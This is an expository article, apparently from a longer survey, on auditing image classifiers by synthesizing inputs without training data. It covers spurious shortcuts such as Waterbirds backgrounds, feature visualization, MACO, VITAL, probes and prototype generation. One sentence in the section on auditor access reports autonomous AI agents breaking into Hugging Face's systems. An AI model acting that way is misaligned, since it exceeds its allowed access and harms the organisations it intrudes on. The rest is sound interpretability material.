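# Finding model failures by synthesizing inputs without access to training data

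## Why test a model with made-up inputs

Synthesized inputs let an examiner test a trained machine-learning model without the data it learned from. The examiner constructs an input, usually an image or text, that makes the model respond strongly or wrongly, and then looks at what the input contains. If an image built to score as high as possible for "waterbird" is mostly water, the model may be recognising the water rather than the bird. These methods are useful because the ordinary test, in which a developer runs the model on examples kept back from training, can miss an error. Many people who have to judge a model also have no suitable examples to run.

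### How a classifier turns pixels into scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The list has three numbers for every pixel (red, green and blue), so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The probability of a class is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If the logits are 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", the probability of "waterbird" is 0.88.

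The network computes layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the logits. A large set of adjustable parameters, called weights, determines how each layer is calculated from the one before. To train the network, a program runs labelled images through it, measures the error, and calculates for each weight how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates of change is called a gradient. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

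The same calculation works on the input. With the weights fixed, it measures how much the waterbird logit would change if one pixel became slightly bluer. Repeating this for all 150,528 numbers in the image gives the gradient of that logit with respect to the input. A small step along the gradient raises the logit, and after many steps the model scores the image highly as a waterbird, whether or not it contains a bird. An examiner who cannot compute gradients has to find good changes by trial and error, sending inputs and watching the scores.

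### An error that the test set hides

Developers usually split one collection of labelled images at random into a training set and a test set. They train the model on the training set, then measure its test accuracy, which is the share of the test set it labels correctly. Because the split is random, both sets share the same regularities. A high test accuracy therefore shows that the model can accurately label new images from the same source, but it does not show which regularities the model uses.

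*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three would also fit a test set made the same way, so that test could not show which rule the network had learned. The network had learned to go by position, and when position no longer predicted shape, it did no better than guessing.

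In this example, position is a spurious feature, which means it accompanied the class in the training data but does not define it. Shape is a core feature because it does define the class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that distinguishing the two takes knowledge of the subject. For example, a hospital's tag on a hand radiograph has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, however well it predicts age in one dataset.

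In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset with a deliberate shortcut that makes the problem measurable in a bird classifier. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of ocean, lake or forest, so that about 95% of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them and about 95% of the landbirds have land.

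| Bird | Background | Training images | A rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | Right |

A rule that ignores the bird entirely gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right. That is 95%, and it would score about 95% on any test set with the same mix. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way did slightly better, with an average test accuracy of 97.3%. On the worst of the four groups it reached only 60.0%. (A pure background rule would score zero there, so this network made some use of the bird.)

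The researchers could see the 60.0% only because they knew the background of every image and gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set. They then reweighted the average to match the training mix. An ordinary test set of 1,000 images would contain about 12 waterbirds on land. If that was the worst group, the network would get about five of them wrong, and nothing would mark those five among the roughly 27 errors. The average also poorly reflects how strongly the network relies on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights more heavily, average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. When they stopped training early, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%.

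If a spurious correlation has no exceptions in the data, a test set from the same source contains no evidence that a model relies on it. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a standard network on Waterbirds without the 240 exceptions to the correlation between bird type and background. Its accuracy across all four groups (the combinations of bird type and background), without reweighting, was 68.4%, compared with 93.6% for a network trained with the exceptions. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.4%, compared with 74.9%. A model that used only the background would have scored 100% on a test set that also lacked exceptions.

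Larger models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tested large general-purpose models that had received no training on the task. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reads images and text, scored 70.6% on its worst group and 86.5% overall, even when instructed to ignore the background. Some of that gap may come from birds that are hard to classify, but *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also concludes, from a wider body of work, that neither size nor newer training methods eliminate spurious features. The stakes are higher in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia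 rate.

### Who has the model but not the data

A developer who suspects that a model is relying on image backgrounds can check by sorting and counting the training images, but few other people have access to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI companies rest on public information and public products. Companies resist giving more access because it might expose trade secrets or personal information (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Access may stay limited even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They worked for six days on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

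Companies that buy or build on someone else's system are in a similar position. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that only a quarter discuss any explicit vendor involvement. Nearly three quarters were internal audits, which were constrained by limited access to datasets and model parameters.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and compute its gradients, but users rarely get the training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 27 open-weight language model releases and found none that met their criterion for replicating the training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) calculated that models that disclose available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

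Privacy can stop hospitals and banks from sharing training data even when they are willing to. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' scans may be free to share the weights but not the scans. A second hospital that adopts the model then has no way to check whether the model's predictions depend on some token in the corner of those scans.

Having the training data would not be enough to find every failure either. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a tool that analyses a model using a dataset can only show how the model treats features the dataset contains. Such a tool will miss an error triggered by something that appears in none of the dataset's images.

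### Methods, and what "data-free" means

Several kinds of methods construct the missing inputs. Feature visualization changes an image step by step to maximize one logit or one unit (a number computed inside the network), so that people can see what it responds to. Prototype generation produces an image meant to show what the model treats as typical of a class. Model inversion reconstructs training inputs, or properties of the training data, from the model's outputs, internal activations or weights. Trigger reconstruction looks for a feature that causes the same error when added to many different inputs. Search through image generators uses a separate pretrained model to produce candidate images, and revises the generator's instructions until the examined model responds. Prompt search looks for text that brings out a particular behaviour in a language model.

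Researchers call many of these methods data-free. None of them uses the examined model's training data, but the term covers three quite different arrangements.

Some methods need only the model and no data. Basic feature visualization, for example, starts from random noise. To keep the image from becoming a meaningless pattern, the researcher has to write rules by hand, such as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Such a rule is a prior, a preference for inputs that resemble real ones.

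Other methods take their prior from an image generator pretrained on other pictures. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) generates every image with FLUX.1-schnell, a pretrained text-to-image model, although it presents its method as free of any dependence on external data. The results look far more natural, but the search can find only what the generator can draw, and the generator adds its own associations. If it was trained on photographs of gulls at sea, it may well put water behind a gull unprompted, and an examiner could mistake this association for one the classifier had learned. These problems are worse with unusual subject matter. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), which also searches through a generator, lists the generator's quality among the threats to its results and warns that they may not carry over to less structured kinds of image.

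The remaining option is to use ordinary photographs unrelated to the training set. SNAFUE, a method from Casper and colleagues, first synthesizes patches that cause misclassifications. It then searches a collection of natural images for those that produce similar activations in the classifier, and keeps the ones that also cause misclassifications. Such photographs are easy to find for a bird classifier, but privacy rules may again restrict an auditor of a radiology model.

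### What counts as a finding

A synthesized image can suggest a hypothesis about a model, but it can also mislead. Casper and colleagues caution that even when a person recognises something in the image, the model may be responding to a hidden pattern in the same pixels. The hypothesis therefore has to be tested on inputs that played no part in the search.

For the second step, Adebayo and colleagues provide a measure called the spurious score. An auditor adds the suspected feature to inputs that lack it and that the model does not assign to the class in question. The score is the share of those inputs that the model then assigns to that class. For the bird classifier, the auditor would paste correctly labeled landbirds from land backgrounds onto water and count how many the model then labels "waterbird". Pasting them onto a different stretch of land would be a sensible control, since the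 pasting itself might change the model's output. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as reliant on a feature when the score exceeds 0.85, and as normal when the score stays below 0.1 for every feature and class they tested. Many of the models an auditor tests will presumably score between these thresholds.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested a waterbird classifier using only its output probabilities and a pretrained generator, starting from the instruction "a picture of a bird". The descriptions that came up most often included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. "Water" is the planted shortcut, but "branch" is harder to interpret. It could reflect the forest backgrounds in Waterbirds, or just that generators often show small birds on branches. To check the words, the researchers used them to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier,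 which then reached 88.6% accuracy on its worst group, close to the 89.9% achieved with the true group labels. This is good evidence that the words were useful, but an outsider without the training data could not have gathered it.

Everyone involved also knew about the water beforehand. Tools that can confirm a suspected flaw can be useless to someone who doesn't already suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that explain a model's individual predictions, and several revealed a hospital tag or a striped pattern to someone who was looking for it. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods helped those who had not been told what to look for. Some methods also pointed to spurious features in models that did not rely on them.

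Each method in the following sections therefore has to be judged on three things: whether it reveals flaws that nobody had listed, how many flaws it misses, and how many false leads it produces. The share of misses is the hardest to measure because it requires a complete list of the model's flaws, which researchers mostly get by planting the flaws themselves. Casper and colleagues found comparatively few cases in which an interpretability tool of any kind had revealed a previously unknown bug.

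## Feature visualization: raising one activation as far as it will go

Many methods in this field grew out of feature visualization. It uses activation maximization, a search for an input that makes one logit or the activation of one internal unit as high as possible.

### The objective and the loop

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the problem in its usual form:

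x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is an image, f(x) is the chosen activation, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less realistic. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and "argmax" means the image that makes the bracketed expression largest.

For a deep network nobody can solve this directly, so a program climbs towards a solution. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give the basic step as x ← x + η ∂f/∂x: take the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, multiply it by a small step size η, and add it to the image. A full version of the loop, which Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, sets out, runs as follows:

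1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Pad, shift, rescale and rotate it slightly at random, then crop it back to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Run the result through the network and read off the chosen activation.
4. Subtract the penalties.
5. Compute the gradient of that total with respect to the image, and move the image a small step along it.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

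Fel and colleagues use 256 rounds, and Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000. The climb can end on a local peak, where every small change lowers the total even though a better image exists elsewhere. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different pictures.

A toy example shows why the result might expose a shortcut. Suppose a classifier reduces each image to two numbers, the amount of water and the amount of bird, and its waterbird score is f = 2·water + 1·bird. The score could rise forever if the input had no limit, so we fix the input's length at 1, meaning that water² + bird² = 1. The gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. We start from (0, 1), which is all bird and no water, add half the gradient, and shrink the result back to length 1, which gives (0.555, 0.832). After three such steps the input is (0.837, 0.547), and it settles at (0.894, 0.447), where the score is 2.236. The final input has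 twice as much water as bird, in proportion to the weights, so anyone looking at it would see that the classifier relies more on water than on the bird.

Searching for the highest-scoring photographs would be a less reliable way to learn what the score depends on. If the score depended only on the bird, the highest-scoring photographs of waterbirds would still mostly contain water, because waterbirds live there. The maximizer would be (0, 1), with no water. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as a main reason to synthesize images, since synthesis separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause.

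### Why the plain version produces noise

Real images have thousands of pixels, and Olah and colleagues report that with λ set to zero, the loop typically produces noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network responds to strongly. They found that carefully tuning the step size does not help. *Fill in the Blanks* (Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older observation about classifiers of handwritten digits, that people would not recognize an image that maximizes the "three" activation as a three.

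Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Suppose that a logit is a weighted sum of an image's 150,528 numbers, with half the weights at 0.01 and half at −0.01, scattered at random. Raising every number with a positive weight by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowering the others by the same amount would add 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15, to the logit, and nobody would notice the change in the image. Brightening a whole patch, as a visible object might, does far less, because the positive and negative weights in the patch mostly cancel. Deep networks behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes to the image are small. The same effect makes possible adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that cause a classifier to err.

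The network's architecture probably contributes too. Many image networks shrink the picture between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. Olah and colleagues observed that the gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern each time it passes back through such a layer, though they do not claim to understand the noise fully. The noise can be worse in newer networks. Fel and colleagues made ten images for each of 1,000 classes with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The images had much more fine detail than photographs do, even though the method was meant to suppress it. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

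The network really does give the noise a high score, but knowing this doesn't help an examiner who wants to find out whether the network will mistake a lake for a duck.

### Constraining the picture

Most developments in the method have been ways to suppress this noise. Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009 with almost no constraints on the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to class logits in 2013, with a penalty on the size of the pixel values. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka added random shifts in Google's work that became known as DeepDream, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image during optimization. Olah and colleagues combined several of these techniques in 2017. Each technique restricts what the final image can contain, so it can also hide something the model responds to.

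The simplest are penalties. Flovik uses two. One is the sum of the squared pixel values, which keeps pixels from extreme values unless they earn their cost in activation. The other is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In each colour channel, with i and j numbering the rows and columns, it is

TV(x) = Σ √[ (x at i+1, j − x at i, j)² + (x at i, j+1 − x at i, j)² ]

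The penalty is zero for a flat area and large for speckle. It also increases at sharp edges, so it discourages genuine outlines and fine textures. Blurring at every step has much the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths small differences but preserves large ones, reduces the problem a little.

At every step, Olah and colleagues randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The program in effect maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions of the picture. This favors patterns that still produce a high activation after small changes, such as a beak or a stretch of water, over patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. The drawback is that a cue confined to one exact position, or to very fine detail, may be lost along with the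 noise.

The program can also adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to stripes one pixel wide, and a Fourier transform converts the pixels into the strengths and positions of those waves. Olah and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the waves, scaled so that broad ones could change more easily. Every image is still possible and the maxima are the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, and with it the local peak that the search reaches. They were unsure whether this only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. They also had to separate the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together, using colour statistics from the training set. Someone without access to that set would have to estimate the statistics from other photographs.

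A more restrictive option is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Gradient ascent adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels. The network can draw the picture at any size. Nearby coordinates usually produce similar colours, so the picture consists of smooth shapes with clean contours, and irregular textures such as feathers or gravel are hard to produce.

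Fel and colleagues measured how much activation drops when the pictures are made more realistic. On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, their method reached an average logit of about 5.1 with random crops and added noise. Removing the crops raised the logit to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real photographs by both of the study's measures. The picture that the network scores highest is therefore not the most readable one. An examiner who adds constraints is guessing what a flaw will look like. For example, if a medical classifier recognized a hospital by the fine grain of its scanner, a total variation penalty could remove that grain from the picture.

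### MACO and VITAL

By 2023 the older method was failing on large networks, no matter how many transformations researchers added. MACO, developed by Fel and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint on the waves that make up an image. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Because people recognize objects mainly by phase, MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases. This halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need to choose λ. The photographs came from ImageNet, but the averages only have to be calculated once, and any large set of ordinary photographs would presumably work. A radiology model might need averages from radiographs, which are harder to get.

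Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on 174 people. Participants judged which of two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered, would activate an output unit more. Those who had first seen MACO's pictures of the unit did significantly better than those who had seen pictures from the 2017 method, which had been the standard technique. The 2017 pictures gave no significant advantage over having no pictures.

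The test did not require anyone to find a flaw, and MACO's rule could make finding one harder. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing spurious features may require images whose waves do not have natural magnitudes. Because MACO fixes the magnitudes at average values, it cannot fill an image with a regular stripe pattern, which concentrates its strength in a few waves, or with a calm lake, which has little fine detail.

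*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of about 50 real images of a class, rather than maximizing an activation. For each channel (the set of units that apply one filter at every position in the image), it sorts the activation values from both sources and penalizes the squared difference between values of equal rank. This discourages the repeated eyes and beaks of older visualizations, since a real photograph rarely activates a channel in so many places.

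VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize than MACO's. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to classify visualizations of a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. CLIP chose the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. ResNet50 itself assigned only 29.4% of MACO's pictures to the class whose logit they were supposed to maximize. Fel and colleagues had reported that other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of MACO's visualizations of a related network. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, and such scores evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

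However, VITAL is probably not a reliable way to find spurious features. If all 50 reference photographs show waterbirds on water, matching their activations will tend to put water in the picture even if the waterbird logit doesn't depend on it. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues address this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target. They mostly omit the weighting for classes because it makes the pictures less complete. With the weighting, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of the spores. That picture is harder to recognize but probably closer to what the classifier uses.

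VITAL is also data-free only in a limited sense, because it needs real images of the class as references. These images can come from outside the training set. When the references were test images, CLIP still recognized 61.6% of the pictures, but the figure fell to 47.3% when the researchers added 20 images from other classes to the reference set.

### What to maximize

The obvious targets to maximize for a class are its logit and its probability. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the logit. The probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. For example, if the logits are 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", lowering the "landbird" logit to −2 raises the probability of "waterbird" from 0.88 to 0.98. Maximizing the logit, however, ignores the other classes, so another class can end up with a higher logit. In one of Görgün and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 classified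 MACO's picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place.

The target can also be a unit inside the network. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post announcing work by Olah and colleagues, describes how early layers of the image classifier GoogLeNet respond to edges, and later ones to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Visualizing an inner unit might therefore reveal a feature that contributes to an error but is hard to see in the image synthesized for the class. But many units respond to several unrelated things. One in GoogLeNet responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and Görgün and colleagues found a channel in ResNet50 that responded to burritos and to dogs' bodies. Showing that a given unit affects a given prediction also takes further work. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*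 (2025) does this by identifying the neurons that contribute to a prediction, then uses MACO to maximize the sum of their activations.

Because single units often respond to a mix of things, researchers also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the activations in a layer. To find a direction for "boat", a researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations caused by boat images from those caused by other images. The researcher then optimizes the synthesized image so that its activations line up with that direction as closely as possible.

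Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used this method to check whether such directions represent what their labels suggest. They trained probes for 148 concepts on the activations of a ResNet50 and generated images that maximized some of the resulting directions. The boat image contained a lot of water, the car image contained road, and the horse image contained grass or hay. These backgrounds were less prominent for directions trained on the outlines of the objects.

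A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers collected images that did not contain the concept but that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a new probe with those as its positive examples. The new probes detected the concept with 74% accuracy despite never having been trained on an example of it, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the new probe's direction from the original "car" probe's direction, the road and vegetation largely faded from the synthesized image. The synthesized images had therefore exposed a real flaw that was not visible in the accuracy figures. The flaw was in the probes, though, and does not show that ResNet50 itself would label empty water as a boat.

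The same study also describes a pattern that feature visualization would probably miss. Many of the probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because visible sky suggests an outdoor scene. The researchers found this by mapping which regions of real photographs mattered to the probe, and they judge that other visualization methods would not easily detect it.

Görgün and colleagues used a method called CRAFT to split the activations for a class into its main directions, then visualized the top five. For "bear" these were an ear, a face, a leg, spiky fur and water. Grass was among the top five for both "rabbit" and "German shepherd". Water and grass are good leads, but to check whether water affects the "bear" prediction, an examiner would still have to add water to pictures without bears and count how many predictions change.

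Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of active features. In *SALVE*, Flovik trained one on a small ResNet and maximized the feature most associated with golf balls. Circles emerged from the noise, followed by the dimpled texture of a golf ball. More surprisingly, the photographs that most activated another feature showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, and suppressing that feature made the network worse at recognizing petrol pumps.

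*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea by learning one set of features for three vision models, then using MACO to maximize the same feature separately in each model. Comparing the resulting images can show where one model associates something extra with a shared feature, which could help an auditor who also has a trusted model. Finding any of these directions requires real images, though not necessarily the examined model's training data.

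### When the strongest feature hides another

In the first toy example, the score added water and bird together, so both appeared in the image. Networks can also combine features as alternatives. Suppose the waterbird score is f = max(3·beak, 2·water), again with an input of length 1. The maximizer is all beak and no water, with a score of 3, because once the beak term is larger, adding water doesn't raise the score and uses up length that could have gone to the beak. But an image of only water scores 2, so a classifier that predicts "waterbird" for any score above 1.5 will label an empty lake a waterbird. The maximizing image doesn't reveal this failure because it contains no water.

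Restarting the search from different noise may help. A search that starts where the water term is larger follows the gradient towards water alone and ends at pure water, with a score of 2. But an examiner who runs the search many times and keeps only the highest-scoring picture will discard that one. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) criticize activation maximization for seeking a single peak. They instead use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to sample many images that activate a feature.

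Olah and colleagues use a diversity term, which penalizes similarity between images that are synthesized together. For two images in the toy example, the total is f(x₁) + f(x₂) − μ·s, where s is the cosine similarity of the two inputs (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they share nothing) and μ is the weight of the penalty. Two beaks give 6 − μ, while one beak and one stretch of water give 3 + 2 = 5. When μ exceeds 1, the total for beak and water is higher, so the second image switches to water and reveals the shortcut.

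This works only if the examiner happens to choose a suitable μ. If the weight on water were 1.6, a lake could still pass the threshold of 1.5, but μ would have to exceed 1.4 before water appeared. The examiner doesn't know the weights and so can't calculate the right value. The examiner also has to request enough images. If the score is max(3·beak, 2.5·feet, 2·water), the first two images will show a beak and a pair of feet, both legitimate, and water will appear only in a third. In a real network, nobody knows how many alternatives there are.

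Working with real images also requires deciding what counts as different. Olah and colleagues compare which channels are active together across each picture, a measure borrowed from methods that imitate artistic styles. By that measure, two beaks with different textures may count as different enough. They report that pushing images to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways.

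The term is still useful. For one GoogLeNet unit, a single synthesized image suggested the top of a dog's head. A diverse set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Grouping real images first and making one visualization for each group can separate the varieties more naturally. Görgün and colleagues did this for three ImageNet classes, with ten groups in each. However, such groups can contain only what somebody has photographed, so if every picture of a waterbird includes the bird, no group will show an empty lake.

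## Prototype generation and the test of natural processing

A synthesized image can raise a logit in a way that no photograph would, because very different patterns of activation in a network's earlier layers can produce the same high score. If an image synthesized for "waterbird" gets its score through units that are inactive for photographs of waterbirds, its visible features may have little to do with how the network processes real birds. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check for this problem. The standard method of feature visualization failed the check, and prototype generation is an attempt to produce images that pass it.

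### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check relies on features shared by photographs of the same class. Most photographs of cats show paws, so a unit that responds to paws should be active for most of them, and a good visualization of the "cat" logit should activate that unit too. Path similarity measures how closely the activations caused by two images match at each layer.

To measure the agreement within a layer, Geirhos and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, a program ranks the layer's units from least to most active, then compares the two rankings. With n units and no ties, the correlation is

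ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. Suppose that a layer has five units, and that their activations are 9, 7, 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat and 40, 2, 30, 10 and 0 for a synthesized cat. The ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The measure takes no account of how large the activations are, which matters here because maximized images usually cause much larger ones than photographs do.

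A correlation of 0.7 means little by itself, since photographs of unrelated things also activate many of the same units. The researchers therefore calculated two reference values for each layer: the average correlation between photographs of the same class (s_same) and between photographs of different classes (s_diff). They then put the visualizations' average correlation with photographs of their own class (s_vis) on a scale between the two:

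scaled similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A visualization scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would.

The researchers used Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, and generated visualizations with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. They visualized units in the last layer because each one stands for a single class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. Comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared a sample.

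Through the first two thirds of the network, the scaled similarity was close to 0. In those layers, a synthesized cat resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. The similarity rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the procedure increases the class's logit and the last layers feed directly into it. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

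Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But they expect agreement in the middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns, and they found none in many of those layers. They conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They also suggest this might be why people in earlier experiments predicted a unit's behaviour better from photographs than from synthesized pictures.

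The result is only a limited problem for someone looking for failures. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a model, though not for confirming a claim about it, and an examiner has to test any suspected flaw on real inputs anyway. But if the network processes the pictures unnaturally, more of the leads will presumably be false. Passing the check would not prove that the processing is natural. Geirhos and colleagues compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot show that a patient is healthy, and they prove separately that a function's maximum guarantees very little about its other values.

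### Generating a prototype

A reply came in 2023, while the criticism was still a preprint. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, argued that the fault lay in how researchers had been making the pictures. They define a prototype as an input that maximizes a class's logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those that natural inputs cause. Their procedure for an ImageNet classifier is as follows (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs):

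1. Fill an image of 224 by 224 pixels with random values.
2. Adjust the pixels until the network gives every class roughly the same probability.
3. Normalize the colours as the network expects, then rescale the image at random to between 70% and 130% of its size, rotate it by up to 180 degrees, and shift it by up to half its width and height.
4. Run the result through the network and compute the loss, which is the negative of the class's logit plus a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels.
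5. Compute the gradient of the loss and change the pixels to reduce it, using Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each pixel value to its recent gradients.
6. Return to step 3, and stop after 512 steps.

Most of this is ordinary feature visualization. The balanced starting image is new, and it keeps the search from beginning with an accidental preference for some class. The program also adjusts pixels instead of waves, because Tagade and Rumbelow found that adjusting waves made the pictures less representative of their classes. The random changes in step 3 are far larger than those in the 2017 method.

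A prototype is defined as having natural internal activations, but the loss contains no term for them. Tagade and Rumbelow instead tried different settings for step 3 and kept the one that gave the most natural activations. They tried five options each for scaling, rotation and shifting, which gave 125 combinations. With each combination they made a prototype of a goldfish and compared the activations it caused in ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet50, with the average activations for 100 photographs of goldfish from the training set.

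The method therefore depends on data somewhat more than its authors suggest. They tuned the settings on photographs of goldfish and left that class out of their tests, but they chose the settings by the same measure that they later used to judge the results. An auditor who has no training data could adopt the published settings. The exact choice may matter little, since the best combination had a similarity of 0.564 and the fifth best 0.560. However, those settings might not suit a model for radiographs, and tuning them again would require radiographs.

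A prototype is even less likely than the 2017 pictures to show a cue tied to one position, such as sky in the upper corners, because it has to work upside down and half out of the frame.

### When a picture scores higher than photographs

To test the prototypes, Tagade and Rumbelow generated one for each of 11 randomly chosen classes and collected 100 photographs per class. They averaged the activations over the 100 photographs, then measured how closely other images matched that average. These are the mean Spearman correlations across all layers:

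| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On Geirhos and colleagues' scale, the ResNet-18 prototypes would score about 1.4 (0.13 / 0.09). But their raw average is only 0.04 higher than that of photographs of the same class, which is less than the reported spread of each average (0.05 to 0.07). The raw values for all three kinds of image are close through most of the network and separate clearly only near the end.

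The researchers also used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between activations and so accounts for their size. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the average than the photographs were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers (82%) and 150 of Inception-V1's 223 layers (67%). When the researchers applied their criterion to rank correlations, it held in only 57% of layers in ResNet-18 and 66% in Inception-V1.

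The most persuasive figures compare prototypes with pictures made by the older method, using the same network and measure. The prototypes for "mosquito net", "Alaskan malamute" and "flute" had correlations of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54 with their class averages. The older pictures had correlations of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, all lower than the 0.41 for photographs of other classes. The comparison covers only three classes, but the gap is wide, and it supports the claim that the unnatural activations came from the older method and are not inevitable.

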